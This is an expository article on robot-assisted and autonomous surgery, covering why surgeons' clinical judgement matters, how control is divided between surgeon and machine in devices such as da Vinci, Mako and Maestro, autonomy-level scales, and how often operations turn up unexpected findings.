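# Keeping the surgeon's clinical judgement in robot-assisted and automated surgery

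## Surgical robots and the case for the surgeon's judgement

In robot-assisted surgery, a powered, computer-controlled device holds, guides or moves the instruments under a surgeon's control or supervision. In the most familiar form, the surgeon directs every movement from a console. Experimental systems have carried out long sequences of surgical steps on animal tissue without anyone operating the controls. As machines take on more of an operation, surgeons, engineers and regulators have to decide what the surgeon's role should be. One common answer is that the surgeon is needed for judgement, because a surgeon will notice anything outside the planned procedure that a machine built only for that procedure will miss.

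A gallbladder removal in Colombo shows what people mean by this. *Multiple bile duct adenomas mimicking hepatic metastases during laparoscopic cholecystectomy* (Subasinghe, Mithushan and colleagues, 2025) describes a 55-year-old man with gallstones, normal blood tests and an ultrasound scan that showed no liver lesions. He had a laparoscopic cholecystectomy, a routine keyhole operation in which the surgeon removes the gallbladder with long instruments passed through small cuts, guided by a camera image on a screen. The camera revealed several firm, whitish nodules scattered over four segments of the liver. They looked like metastases, deposits spread from a cancer elsewhere in the body. The surgeons removed the gallbladder as planned and cut out small wedges of liver containing nodules for a pathologist to examine. The nodules were bile duct adenomas, which are rare and benign. A colonoscopy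 and blood tests for tumour markers showed no sign of cancer, and follow-up at three months found nothing wrong.

The discovery therefore changed little for this patient, but nobody could have known that from looking at his liver. *An Unusual Presentation of Occult Small-Cell Neuroendocrine Carcinoma as Acalculous Cholecystitis* describes a 69-year-old man whose surgeons also found what looked like metastases while removing his gallbladder. In his case, the biopsy showed lung cancer that had spread to the liver. Aisin (2026), in *Incidental Metastatic High-Grade Neuroendocrine Carcinoma Diagnosed by Liver Biopsy During Cholecystectomy*, reports a similar diagnosis in a 70-year-old woman. But scans had already shown an abnormal liver in both of those patients, so their surgeons had a warning that the Colombo team lacked.

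If a machine had done the dissection in Colombo, it might have freed the gallbladder from the liver just as neatly. The nodules were not the target of the operation, and a system can remove a gallbladder without being able to recognise them. The camera would probably have captured some of them, but a person or software would still have had to notice them. Software might have flagged them. A surgeon watching the screen might have stopped the machine and asked for a biopsy, or might have been watching only the clips going onto the bile duct. If nobody had reacted, this man would probably have come to no harm, but a patient with real metastases would have gone home with an undiagnosed cancer. No robot took part in the Colombo operation, so the case illustrates the worry but is not evidence of how robots perform.

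### What a surgical robot is

The best-known surgical robot, the da Vinci, is made by the American company Intuitive. It is teleoperated, meaning that its instruments copy the movements of the surgeon's hands. The surgeon sits at a console a short distance from the operating table, looks at a magnified view from a camera inside the patient and moves a pair of hand controls. Sensors read the position of the controls, a computer converts the readings into commands (usually scaling the movements down and filtering out tremor), and motors in the robot's arms move the instruments. This has to happen fast, and robotic control systems tend to run at 100 to 1,000 cycles a second, according to *Rethinking Autonomous Surgery* (Battaglia, Boehm and colleagues, 2021).

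Part of the appeal of surgical robots is mechanical. A straight instrument passing through a small port in the abdominal wall can tilt in two directions, turn about its own axis, and slide in and out. That gives it four kinds of movement, compared with six for a free hand. The da Vinci's instruments have a small wrist near the tip, inside the patient, which restores some of the lost movement.

The da Vinci does not operate by itself. Battaglia and colleagues class it as a system with no intelligence of its own and contrast it with machines such as ROBODOC, which does orthopaedic work autonomously under supervision, and CyberKnife, which delivers radiation treatment. When they wrote, most surgical robots in or near clinical use were at one end or the other of the scale engineers use to grade autonomy, with few in between.

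The surgeon is also one member of a team. An anaesthetist keeps the patient unconscious and stable, a scrub nurse handles the sterile instruments, a circulating nurse fetches and coordinates, and there are often assistants and trainees. *Evolving surgical teams in the age of artificial intelligence and robotics* (2026), a review article, describes how technology has changed the way these people work together. In open surgery, only the surgeon and the assistants see the wound directly. Camera-based surgery shows everyone the same picture, so a nurse or trainee could in principle be the first to point out a nodule. Robotic surgery moves the surgeon away from the bedside, and with some consoles the surgeon's face is inside a viewer for most of the operation, which changes how the team communicates. The surgeon remains the main decision-maker throughout, but the review warns that surgeons who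 see themselves as the *only* decision-maker sometimes dismiss colleagues' concerns, at times with catastrophic results.

Robotic surgery is now widespread. *From Instrument-Mounted Demonstrations to In-Vivo Execution* (Yee, Oh and colleagues, 2026) gives a figure of about 3.15 million da Vinci procedures worldwide in 2025. This matches the manufacturer's preliminary, unaudited figure of approximately 3,153,000, up about 18 per cent from 2,683,000 in 2024 (Intuitive, 2026). Rosa, in *From the Desk of Dave Rosa, CEO*, gives over 3.2 million for 2025, but he includes procedures with Ion, a different Intuitive robot that works inside the body's natural passages. He counts more than 20.4 million procedures with the company's technology since the first patient in 1997. In its results for the third quarter of 2026, Intuitive (2026) reported about 14 per cent more da Vinci procedures than in the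 same quarter a year earlier, and 12,094 da Vinci systems installed at the end of September.

These are one company's counts of its own product, so they leave out other makers' robots and don't show how much surgery is still done by hand. Yee and colleagues cite a national sample of American hospital admissions from 2012 to 2019, in which 24.2 per cent of minimally invasive abdominal operations were robotic and the rest used ordinary laparoscopic instruments. The robotic share is presumably higher now.

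Almost all of the argument about judgement concerns machines that do more than the da Vinci, whose instruments a surgeon moves. Some, such as ROBODOC and CyberKnife, already treat patients, each doing a narrow range of work on bone or with radiation. Robots that carry out the steps of a keyhole operation on soft organs, as the imagined machine in Colombo would, are still experimental, and researchers test them on animals or animal tissue. Yee and colleagues' robot, for instance, removed the appendix in three of four live rabbits while a surgeon told it which phase of the operation to carry out.

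### Symbiosis

People who want surgeon and robot to work as partners often call this relationship "symbiosis". J. C. R. Licklider, an American psychologist who became one of the founders of interactive computing, brought the term from biology into computing in *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (1960). His example was the fig tree, which cannot reproduce without the wasp that pollinates it and which the wasp's larvae depend on for food. He wanted people and computers to be coupled about as closely, each supplying what the other lacked.

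Licklider was interested in thinking and did not discuss surgery. In 1957 he tried to record how he spent his working hours, and found that about 85 per cent of his "thinking" time went on preparing to think, by looking things up, plotting graphs and making other people's figures comparable. He thought a machine could do most of this better. People would set the goals, form the hypotheses, choose the criteria and judge the results. They would also handle very improbable situations and step in when the computer had no suitable routine.

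Licklider took improbable situations seriously because their probabilities add up to a total "often much too large to neglect". In a hypothetical example, if 200 different surprises could each occur independently in one operation out of 2,000, hardly any of them would be worth a programmer's time, yet nearly one operation in ten would involve at least one. The growths in the Colombo case are also rare. Subasinghe and colleagues cite an older series in which pathologists found bile duct adenomas in five of 50,000 autopsies.

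Licklider distinguished symbiosis from two other arrangements of people and machines, and his distinctions apply fairly well to surgery. In the first, the "mechanically extended man", a phrase he took from an earlier writer, the person supplies all the initiative and the machine only extends the arm or the eye. A teleoperated da Vinci is close to this. At the opposite extreme are systems that were designed for full automation but fell short, so people still do whatever proved too hard to automate. Licklider called these "semi-automatic" and said they were not symbiotic. In the rabbit experiment, which somewhat resembles these systems, the surgeon chose the phase because the software meant to identify it from the video had failed with the camera used in the live animals.

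Human-machine symbiosis in surgery is a partnership in which surgeon and robot each do what they do better and depend on each other. The robot might hold tissue steady for an hour or place a row of even stitches, while the surgeon decides what the operation is for and whether it is still the right one. Licklider also gave the machine a secondary role in diagnosis and pattern recognition, so software that marked an odd patch of liver for the surgeon to assess would fit his idea. He did not think the division of labour was permanent. He conceded that machines might one day outdo the human brain at most of its functions, and thought the partnership might last ten or five hundred years before then.

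### Wider clinical judgement

The surgeon's part in this partnership is *wider clinical judgement*, the ability to weigh the whole patient, including matters outside the planned procedure, and to change the plan. It is easy to confuse with two other qualities of good surgeons.

Manual skill, such as cutting in the right layer, controlling bleeding or tying a knot that holds, is separate from knowledge of the procedure. Before cutting anything in a gallbladder removal, a careful surgeon clears away fat and fibrous tissue until just two structures, the duct and the artery, can be seen running into the gallbladder. Surgeons call this the critical view of safety, and the Colombo team demonstrated it. Knowledge of the procedure includes knowing that this step is necessary and what to do when the artery bleeds or the duct runs in an unusual place, even though an unusual duct may surprise the surgeon.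 A textbook on gallbladder surgery covers these matters because they affect the removal of the gallbladder.

The nodules did not affect the removal of the gallbladder, so a surgeon with perfect technique who knew every step of the operation could still have closed without taking a biopsy. The Colombo surgeons judged that the nodules might be important but that the planned operation should still go ahead. They sampled two areas of the liver during the same anaesthetic and ordered further tests afterwards. For a frail patient who was bleeding, it might have been better to finish quickly and do a scan the following week.

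Aisin draws a related distinction between a correct diagnosis and a complete one. The woman in that report had a diseased gallbladder, and removing it was reasonable, but her pain and abnormal liver tests persisted because she also had cancer. Wider judgement includes asking whether the condition being operated on accounts for everything wrong with the patient.

Clinical judgement is an ability that people exercise to varying degrees, so a surgeon's presence does not guarantee it, and some of it may come from the anaesthetist or the nurse. The definition also does not limit it to humans. If it did, the case for keeping the surgeon would be true by definition and could not be tested.

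### The argument in five premises

Versions of the argument are common in writing on surgical robots. Battaglia and colleagues separate *automatic* behaviour, in which a robot runs through fixed movements, from *autonomous* behaviour, in which it changes its plan in response to unexpected events. They call the ability to deal with the unexpected the "ultimate benchmark" for comparing a robot with a human being. Since the artificial intelligence of 2021 fell well short of it, and since the legal and ethical questions were also open, they concluded that a human should stay in the robot's control loop, at least in the near term. (What "in the loop" demands of the human varies a good deal from one author to the next.)

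Spelled out, the case for the surgeon's judgement needs five premises:

1. Operations turn up things that matter to the patient and lie outside the planned procedure.
2. An automated system will not recognise or weigh them.
3. A surgeon working with the system will.
4. The surgeon will also catch the machine's errors and can take over in time.
5. The gain from all this exceeds what it costs to require a surgeon.

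The first three are needed together. The surgeon's wider judgement would add little if operations hardly ever turned up anything of the kind, or if software could detect it reliably and respond sensibly. Nor would that judgement help the patient if the surgeon also missed the nodules. The wording "working with the system" matters because the surgeons in Colombo held the instruments themselves, whereas *Evolving surgical teams in the age of artificial intelligence and robotics* foresees surgeons supervising, coordinating and making high-level decisions. Experiments are needed to test whether a supervising surgeon would notice what an operating surgeon would.

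Catching the robot's errors is a different job from handling surprises. A robot can make a mistake during the task its engineers designed it for, such as closing a clip on the wrong duct. That is a reason to have a surgeon standing by even if operations never produced surprises. But the surgeon must act quickly as well as judge well, because a correct decision is too late once the duct has been cut.

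The argument's last premise, which is easy to leave out, is that the cancers found and injuries avoided through a surgeon's judgement outweigh the demands on surgeons' time. That time is expensive and, in much of the world, scarce. The same review cites an estimated shortfall of about 143 million operations a year, and robots can do less to close that gap if each needs its own fully trained surgeon. The balance could differ between a teaching hospital and a district with no surgeon.

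Some reasons for keeping a surgeon involved would hold even if a machine found every nodule on every liver. A patient may want a person to take responsibility for cutting them open, and may have agreed to the operation on that understanding. If the patient is harmed, someone has to answer for it, and Battaglia and colleagues ask whether that would be the surgeon, the hospital, the engineer or even the robot. These reasons could justify a surgeon's involvement even if it made the operation no safer.

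## How control is divided between surgeon and robot

The case for keeping the surgeon's judgement depends partly on what the surgeon does while the robot works. A surgeon who guides every cut has to look closely at the tissue to do so, while one who watches the robot carry out a plan they approved may notice different things.

Engineers describe the division by splitting the work into functions. *Performance and Capability Assessment in Surgical Subtask Automation* (Nagy and Haidegger, 2022) sets out a scheme from an international technical report on medical equipment, which separates generating options (planning), selecting one (deciding), executing it (acting) and monitoring the result (sensing). In a gallbladder removal, sensing includes seeing which tube in the camera image is the duct, and planning includes working out which tissue to clear first. Deciding is committing to close a clip,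 and acting is closing it. A machine can take over part of one function and leave the rest to the surgeon, and most surgical robots on sale do roughly that.

### Teleoperation

In teleoperation, as with the da Vinci, the surgeon plans, decides and supplies every movement. The robot helps with sensing only through its picture, and with acting only by copying. Scaling the movements down, or motion scaling, is a multiplication:

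instrument movement = s × hand movement

If the scaling factor s is 0.2, moving the hand 20 mm moves the instrument 4 mm, and a 0.5 mm tremor shrinks to 0.1 mm even before the computer filters it. However, moving the instrument 100 mm would take 500 mm of hand movement. Surgeons avoid reaching that far by using a clutch, which disconnects the hand controls so that they can bring their hands back to a comfortable position and carry on.

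The robot scales down the surgeon's hand movements without taking the patient's anatomy into account. If a surgeon mistakes the main bile duct for the small duct that drains the gallbladder, the robot will make a precise cut in the wrong duct.

### Shared control

In shared control, the surgeon and the robot guide the same movement at the same time. A well-established example is knee replacement with Mako, a robotic arm sold by Stryker. The surgeon must saw the ends of the bones to fit an implant without cutting the ligaments and other soft tissue around the joint.

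Planning begins with a CT scan, which the software turns into a three-dimensional model of the patient's bones. The surgeon uses the model to choose where the implant will go, and the planned cuts define a region where the saw may move. In the operating room, the team matches the model to the real leg, a step called registration, and an optical detector then tracks where things are. The surgeon holds the saw, decides when to cut and pushes the blade through the bone. The robot's arm resists if the blade reaches the edge of the permitted region.

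The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA, 2024) published the manufacturer's summary of the system when it cleared a revised version for sale. The summary describes the arm as a tool holder or guide that works by "passively constraining" the preparation of the bone. Innolitics' *Mako Total Knee Application*, an online copy of a later submission, gives the same intended use, so the division of labour does not seem to have changed.

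Engineers call this kind of boundary a virtual fixture or an active constraint. A simple version works on velocity. Let v be the velocity that the surgeon gives the saw, and let n be an arrow of length one pointing straight into the protected zone. When the saw is at the boundary, the computer works out how much of v points into the zone and removes that part:

v_allowed = v − max(0, v·n) n

If the surgeon pushes the saw at 4 mm per second along the boundary and 3 mm per second into it, the computer cancels the motion into the boundary and the saw slides along the edge at 4 mm per second. If the surgeon pulls away from the protected zone, the max term is zero and the computer leaves the movement unchanged. A real device may push back with a force that grows as the tool presses harder, so the tool can move slightly past the boundary.

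This method suits bone because bone is rigid. Mako's clearance covers knee procedures in which the surgeon can relate rigid bony structures to the CT model. A gallbladder moves with the patient's breathing and changes shape when lifted, so a boundary drawn on a scan taken before surgery would soon be in the wrong place. Attanasio, Scaglioni and colleagues, in *Autonomy in Surgical Robotics* (2021), considered the problem solved for specific orthopaedic uses such as Mako's but unsolved for soft tissue.

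Even on bone, any mistake in the plan or the registration carries over to the boundary. If the model sits 2 mm too far back, so does the edge of the protected zone, and the arm will enforce it just as firmly. A surgeon who knows what the knee should look like may be able to see that the blade is in the wrong place, which is one practical reason for having the surgeon hold the saw.

Another form of shared control mixes the surgeon's command with the robot's all the time, wherever the instrument is:

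u = a·u_surgeon + (1 − a)·u_robot

Here u is the instrument's commanded velocity, and a is the surgeon's share of control, between 0 and 1. Setting a to 1 gives teleoperation, and setting it to 0 leaves the movement entirely to the robot. Suppose a is 0.75, the surgeon commands 8 mm per second to the right, and the robot's planned path has a velocity of 4 mm per second in the same direction. The instrument moves at 0.75 × 8 + 0.25 × 4 = 7 mm per second.

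If the surgeon then stops moving, the formula still gives 1 mm per second, because the robot keeps its quarter share. A surgeon who sees something worrying could not halt this system by holding still. The system would need a separate way to stop, such as a pedal that cuts the power or an automatic increase in the surgeon's share, a, when the surgeon resists.

*Human-Robot collaboration in surgery* (Colan, Davila and colleagues, 2025), a review of robots that assist surgeons, describes a laboratory system that used "dominance factors" to divide the work of pulling and cutting artificial tissue between human and robot. These factors seem to play the role of *a*. Automated pulling shortened the task compared with pure teleoperation, and most of the cuts stayed within boundaries of 5 mm either side. The result is encouraging for the method, but 5 mm is roughly the width of a bile duct, so the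 accuracy is not close to good enough for gallbladder surgery.

### Approving a plan for the machine to carry out

Some machines move the cutting tool themselves once a surgeon has approved a plan. TSolution One, made by Think Surgical, prepares bone for hip and knee implants. *Levels of autonomy in FDA-cleared surgical robots* (Lee, Baker and colleagues, 2024) describes how the planning software designs a procedure around the patient's anatomy, and the robot then mills the bone while the surgeon watches the monitor and the cutting tool. The software and the surgeon share the planning, the surgeon decides, and the robot acts. The surgeon and the robot both do some of the sensing, but the surgeon has to watch for anything the robot does not measure.

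A surgeon using Mako can stop cutting by not pushing, whereas a milling robot keeps cutting until it finishes the plan or somebody intervenes.

Urologists use a similar arrangement to treat an enlarged prostate. The AquaBeam robot, made by Procept BioRobotics, removes prostate tissue with a high-pressure water jet. The surgeon passes a handpiece up the urethra and uses ultrasound to complete a map of the tissue to be removed. The robot then moves the jet over the mapped area.

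In a newer model, HYDROS, software can draft the map. Innolitics' *HYDROS Robotic System (HY1000)*, a copy of the FDA file from October 2025, describes this optional feature, called FirstAssist AI. In a cross-section of the prostate, the software finds the nozzle and the outline of the gland. In a lengthwise view, it places landmarks at the bladder neck, at the middle of the prostate, and where the treatment starts and ends. The surgeon can move the landmarks, and a physician must authorise the treatment on the surgeon's screen or with a button on the device. FDA's conditions for this type of machine include training physicians to override or stop the jet.

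FirstAssist AI draws a first outline of the prostate, and the surgeon still makes the decision. However, a surgeon can approve a plausible outline at a glance, whereas drawing one requires looking at the whole edge. The clearance of this version relied on bench tests and included no clinical data, so it offers no evidence about how patients fare when surgeons start from the software's outline.

### Automating the camera

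Robots can also take over a supporting task, most obviously moving the camera, and leave the operating to the surgeon. In ordinary keyhole surgery an assistant usually holds the camera, and on a da Vinci the surgeon steers it from the console. *Language-Conditioned Behavioral Cloning for Autonomous Endoscope Guidance* (Rodriguez, Mazza and colleagues, 2026) points out that both arrangements add work.

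Maestro, made by the French company Moon Surgical, is a current example. Its two motorised arms stand at the operating table and hold a camera and ordinary keyhole instruments. The surgeon moves an instrument freely by its handle while the motors carry the weight. When the surgeon lets go, the arm holds the instrument in place.

In March 2025, FDA (2025) cleared a version (K242323) with ScoPilot, an optional function that the surgeon can switch on to make the camera follow a chosen instrument. The software finds the instrument tips in the video and tracks the chosen one, and the arm moves the camera accordingly. Moon Surgical developed the tip-recognition software using machine learning and then froze it, so it does not keep learning during operations. The company tested this software on separate videos that included instrument brands that were not in the training data. It also tested the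 system on cadavers, and tested its emergency stop, delays and response to corrupted video. If the system detects a fault, brakes lock the arms.

The idea of a self-guided camera is older than the machine learning now used for it. Moon Surgical's application compared Maestro with AutoLap, an earlier camera holder that could also follow a chosen instrument. Rodriguez and colleagues cite a 1999 experiment that compared a self-guided camera with one held by a person.

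It is hard to say who controls the camera while ScoPilot is on. According to the manufacturer's summary, the surgeon "remains in control of laparoscope positioning". Agler (2026), an FDA official, describes it in *Autonomous Decision-making in Medical Devices* as "autonomously moving the camera" to keep the instrument centred. Both descriptions are defensible. The surgeon steers the camera because it follows the surgeon's instrument. But a surgeon who moves a dissecting instrument is usually thinking about the tissue, and the picture changes as a side effect.

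In June 2025, the FDA cleared another version of Moon Surgical's system (FDA, 2025). The copy of the file published by Innolitics shows that this version can send its logs over 5G or Wi-Fi. Its predetermined change control plan lets Moon Surgical make certain changes to the ScoPilot software, agreed in advance, without applying again. Agler's other example of machine learning in the operating room, a function of Covidien's Touch Surgery Aide, helps only with sensing. It marks the place on the screen where an instrument left the view and does not move anything.

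Good camera work involves more than keeping an instrument in the middle of the picture. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Strategy-Supervised Autonomous Laparoscopic Camera Control via Event-Driven Graph Mining* that most existing systems track where the tool is but not what the surgeon is doing. They extracted camera-handling strategies from surgical videos and trained a model to choose among them. On silicone models and pig tissue, their system centred the view with 35 per cent less error than junior surgeons, and it reduced shaking by 62 per cent. These figures measure how steady and well centred the picture was, but such a picture may not be the one the surgeon needs.

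Rodriguez and colleagues argue that the right view depends on what the surgeon intends to do next, which a computer cannot always infer from the image, so they let the surgeon ask for a view out loud. They trained their software on 235 demonstrations of six camera tasks and tested each task ten times on an artificial abdomen. The software succeeded every time at moving in on a working area, pulling back for an overview and staying still. It succeeded eight times out of ten at finding an instrument, eight at following one and five at levelling the horizon. Following an instrument took about 35 seconds on average, compared with 13 for a human operator. The software used only the current frame, so it had no record of where the camera had already pointed.

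Colan and colleagues reviewed 32 studies of robotic assistants. About 70 per cent were about guiding the camera, and these generally reported less work for the surgeon. None of the 32 studies were done on patients. Most used artificial models, and the rest used simulations or animal tissue.

Camera control is a supporting task, but it matters to clinical judgement because nobody can notice what the camera does not show. A camera that follows the dissecting instrument will give a good view of the gallbladder but may leave out much of the liver, where the Colombo nodules were. The surgeon can switch the function off and look around, but has to think of doing so. A human assistant told to keep the instruments in view might also miss the nodules.

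### Supervised autonomy

Under supervised autonomy, the robot carries out a task by itself while a surgeon watches and can stop or correct it. The milling robot and the water jet already work this way while cutting. Surgeons can approve nearly everything in advance, because bone keeps its shape and the jet treats a small, mapped area.

Soft organs make this harder because the tissue moves as the robot works on it, so any detailed plan soon goes out of date. The robot has to keep sensing and replanning, and it makes many small decisions that no surgeon has approved individually. In Yee and colleagues' rabbit experiment, for instance, the surgeon chose each phase and the robot worked out the movements within it. The surgeon's approval therefore covers less of what happens than it does in bone milling, and more depends on how well the surgeon watches.

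### Levels of autonomy

Engineers often summarise these arrangements as a level of autonomy. In *Medical robotics*, Yang, Cambias and colleagues (2017) proposed six levels for medical robots, which they noted lacked a scale like the one for self-driving cars. Lee and colleagues adapted the idea into the Levels of Autonomy in Surgical Robotics (LASR) scale.

| Level | Yang and colleagues | LASR |
|---|---|---|
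| 0: no autonomy | The robot follows the user's commands. Includes teleoperation with motion scaling. | There is no robot. |
| 1: robot assistance | The robot guides or supports a movement while the human keeps continuous control, as with a virtual fixture. | The surgeon controls every movement directly and continuously. Includes teleoperation, tremor filtering and motion constraints. |
| 2: task autonomy | A human starts a specific task and the robot performs it, such as a row of stitches along a line the surgeon has indicated. | The robot performs preprogrammed actions that the surgeon selects, using information that the surgeon supplies. |
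| 3: conditional autonomy | The system generates strategies, and a human selects or approves one. | The robot proposes strategies for the individual patient, the surgeon chooses or revises one, and the robot carries it out. |
| 4: high autonomy | The robot makes medical decisions under a doctor's supervision, like a surgeon in training. | The robot selects the best plan, carries it out once the surgeon approves, makes minor changes and may ask for help. |
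| 5: full autonomy | The robot performs an entire operation and needs no human. | The robot plans and operates without approval, and copes with all adverse conditions. |

As the level of autonomy rises, the robot takes over acting, then planning, then deciding. Yang and colleagues describe the step from Level 1 to Level 2 as a change from continuous to discrete control. At Level 2, the surgeon gives an instruction and then watches, instead of guiding the movement throughout. At Level 3 the robot also produces the plan, and at Level 4 it chooses between plans.

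Lee and colleagues used LASR to grade the surgical robots that the FDA cleared between 2015 and 2023. They screened 37,981 records and identified 49 robots, 15 of which had first reached the market before 2015 and had since gained new capabilities. They placed 42 robots (86 per cent) at Level 1, four (8 per cent) at Level 2, three (6 per cent) at Level 3 and none at Level 4 or 5.

The Level 2 group consisted of AquaBeam; a handheld knee-surgery tool that compensates for the surgeon's hand movements; a robot for guiding instruments through blood vessels; and Senhance, a keyhole surgery robot with automated camera control. The Level 3 group consisted of TSolution One; a robot that proposes a plan for prostate biopsies; and ARTAS, which harvests hair follicles for transplants.

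The review counted robot models rather than operations, so the da Vinci adds no more to the Level 1 total than a rarely used robot. The share of robotic operations at Level 1 is therefore probably higher than 86 per cent. The review left out radiation machines such as CyberKnife because they make no incision. Only one researcher screened the records, and another might have classified a few borderline devices differently. Clearance is also limited evidence of clinical performance. Most of the robots went through the FDA's 510(k) route, in which a company shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market, and only 19 of the 49 had clinical testing data.

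The search ended in December 2023, so the figures are out of date. HYDROS and ScoPilot came later, and the FDA cleared another version of AquaBeam on 23 June 2026. These systems do more within particular tasks, but none is close to a general robotic surgeon. *Toward autonomous robotic-assisted and microrobotic surgery* (2026) still places commercial systems at the lower levels of autonomy and describes the highest as not yet achieved.

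### Where the scales run into difficulty

The same robot can have different autonomy levels on different scales. Yang and colleagues put teleoperation at Level 0, and so do Attanasio and colleagues, who wrote in 2021 that commercial surgical robots were still "solidly resting" there. On the LASR scale, teleoperation is Level 1, and Level 0 is only for operations without a robot. Much of the difference between the 2021 assessment and the 2024 count therefore comes from the definitions rather than from a change in the industry.

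Papers disagree more about bone milling. Lee and colleagues put TSolution One at Level 3, but *Surgery 4.0* (2026) counts robotic bone milling as Level 4, along with laser eye surgery, in which the surgeon sets the parameters and the laser reshapes the cornea by itself. *Surgery 4.0* seems to give most weight to who acts on the tissue, whereas LASR's levels also depend on who made the plan and who chose it. Under LASR's wording, a laser that runs a programmed sequence from parameters the surgeon entered looks more like Level 2. The term "supervised autonomy" is also ambiguous, because Nagy and Haidegger use it for Level 3, while other writers use it for any task a robot performs while a surgeon watches.

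A single robot can also be at different levels for different tasks. With Maestro, the surgeon moves the instruments by hand and the software moves the camera, so one could put the instruments at Level 1 and the camera at Level 2. One could also keep the camera at Level 1, because the surgeon's instrument steers it continuously. LASR grades each robot by its highest capability, so a robot whose only autonomous part is the camera gets the camera's level.

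Manufacturers may have a financial reason to emphasise the surgeon's control in these descriptions. Agler warned developers that adding autonomy can move a device from the moderate-risk class to one that requires the FDA's most demanding review. Yang and colleagues cite a survey that put the average cost of reaching the market at about $31 million through the 510(k) route and $94 million through the stricter one.

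Software can change a robot's level of autonomy without changing how it moves. The review rated AquaBeam at Level 2, and the surgeon prepared its map. HYDROS also removes tissue with a water jet, but its software can propose the map, which meets most of LASR's requirements for Level 3. Under LASR, a Level 3 robot should also monitor the operation and update its strategy, so HYDROS's level isn't obvious.

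The most serious difficulty for the argument about judgement is that a level describes a robot's independence within a task but not how wide the task is. ARTAS reached Level 3 by choosing and harvesting hairs, while the da Vinci is at Level 1 when a surgeon uses it to remove a cancer. That doesn't mean the hair robot is closer to having a surgeon's judgement. HYDROS can outline a prostate, but its map doesn't show whether the prostate is the only cause of the man's symptoms. Lee and colleagues accept that levels also cannot fully classify risk, because risk depends on the procedure.

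This problem persists even at Level 4 of LASR, where a robot may ask the surgeon for help when conditions change so much that its uncertainty exceeds a safe limit. That would be useful if the gallbladder were badly scarred and the robot could not find the duct. But nodules elsewhere on the liver need not make the robot any less certain about the duct, so it could finish the operation without alerting the surgeon. Such findings could prompt a call for help only if the robot were looking for them or could at least recognise them as unusual. Yang and colleagues compare Level 4 with a surgeon in training, but a trainee has been to medical school, and the definition does not require the robot to know any medicine beyond its task.

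### One gallbladder removal, step by step

The table below shows what people and the machine each do in a routine gallbladder removal, first with a da Vinci and then with Maestro and ScoPilot. The two systems are alternatives, since with Maestro the surgeon does the cutting by hand.

Other products might add some help with sensing. Senhance's maker advertises software that identifies anatomical structures and safety hazards. According to Lee and colleagues, however, the machine-learning features that companies had reported to FDA were limited to tasks such as camera control and measurement. With either robot in the table, the surgeon and the team still make every decision about the patient.

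| Step | Surgeon and team | da Vinci | Maestro with ScoPilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the operation | Weigh the symptoms, scans and other illnesses, and agree a plan with the patient | No part | No part |
| Making the ports | Cut the openings, insert the ports and set up the robot | Holds the camera and instruments once attached | Holds the camera and can hold an instrument |
| Looking round the abdomen | Inspect the liver and nearby organs, and decide whether anything looks wrong | Moves the camera as the surgeon directs | Holds the camera wherever the surgeon puts it |
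| Lifting the gallbladder | Grasp it and judge how hard to pull | Copies the pull, then holds the position | Holds the grasper in place after the surgeon lets go |
| Clearing tissue from the duct and artery | Dissect, and work out what each structure is | Copies and scales the surgeon's movements | Moves the camera to follow the chosen instrument |
| Confirming the critical view of safety | Decide whether it is safe to clip and cut | Shows the picture | Holds the camera still |
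| Clipping and cutting | Place the clips and cut the duct and artery | Copies the surgeon's movements | Holds the camera or follows the instrument |
| Freeing the gallbladder from the liver | Dissect and control any bleeding | Copies and scales the surgeon's movements | Moves the camera to follow the chosen instrument |
| Dealing with an unexpected nodule | Notice it, then decide whether to take a biopsy, ask a colleague or investigate later | Copies the surgeon's movements if there is a biopsy | Holds the camera on the nodule once the surgeon has found it |
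| Finishing | Remove the gallbladder, check for bleeding, close the openings and arrange any follow-up | Copies the surgeon's movements until the team detaches it | Holds the camera during the final check |

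## Findings outside the planned operation

The Colombo nodules are a single case, so they don't show how often surgeons find something outside the plan. Surgeons have counted unexpected findings in several common operations. The rates range from fewer than one patient in a thousand to about one in seven, partly because the counts include different things.

### What counts as an incidental finding

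An incidental finding is something of possible medical importance that a surgical team unexpectedly discovers while operating for another reason. A complication, such as a bowel tear from an instrument, doesn't qualify because the operation itself causes it.

Unusual anatomy isn't an incidental finding if it affects the planned procedure. Vasas and colleagues (2026) in Doncaster, England, operated on two patients whose small bowel began on the right side of the abdomen instead of the left. Both were having a gastric bypass, in which the surgeon makes a small pouch from the top of the stomach and joins it to the small bowel. The surgeons had to trace the bowel to its starting point before they could go on, so the unusual anatomy was a problem within the procedure. A finding also isn't incidental if scans had already suggested it.

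These distinctions affect the reported rate of unexpected findings. Vasas and colleagues reviewed 2,387 first-time weight-loss operations and reported unexpected findings in 46 patients (1.9 per cent). Of these, 19 had a hernia of the diaphragm, nearly always a hiatus hernia, in which part of the stomach bulges up into the chest. The surgeons repaired the hernias partly to stop the reshaped stomach from sliding upwards later, so they were directly relevant to the planned operation. Excluding these patients and the two with misplaced bowels leaves 25, or about 1 per cent.

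Many tumours are found only when a pathologist examines the removed organ under a microscope. Those discoveries don't support the case for the surgeon's judgement, since a hospital can send an organ to the laboratory whether a surgeon or a machine removed it. Yet papers on gallbladder cancer often reserve the word "incidental" for these tumours, as *Incidental Gallbladder Cancer After Cholecystectomy for Presumed Benign Biliary Disease* (2026) does.

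### How often surgeons see them

Of the 25 patients in Doncaster, 13 had what looked like gastrointestinal stromal tumours (GISTs), which grow in the wall of the stomach or bowel and are often harmless, though some become malignant. Seven patients had cirrhosis (severe scarring of the liver), one had cancer deposits on the lining of the abdomen, and four had harmless pancreas or spleen tissue in the wrong place.

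Vasas and colleagues describe removing a tumour, taking a liver biopsy or stopping the operation in 20 of the 25 patients, or 0.8 per cent of everyone they operated on. They wrote that they had to modify the operation in all 25, but by their own account they left the misplaced tissue and one suspected small-bowel tumour alone. They put the number of weight-loss operations worldwide at about 580,000 a year, so if Doncaster is typical, surgeons would act on a finding in nearly 5,000 patients a year.

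An older series had similar results. *Unexpected pathology during laparoscopic bariatric surgery* (Finnell, Madan and colleagues, 2007) reported nine unexpected growths in eight of 398 patients (2 per cent). Surgeons removed eight of the growths and biopsied the other. They completed every planned operation, and none of the eight patients had complications. Most growths were benign, but two were gastrointestinal stromal tumours (GISTs).

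Such rates depend on where surgeons look. *Management of incidental ovarian tumors in patients undergoing gastric bypass* reports ovarian masses with a median size of 11 cm in ten women, 2.5 per cent of those studied. The Doncaster surgeons listed no ovarian masses, although four in five of their patients were women. Their patients may have differed, earlier tests may have detected such masses, or the surgeons may have had less reason to look into the pelvis.

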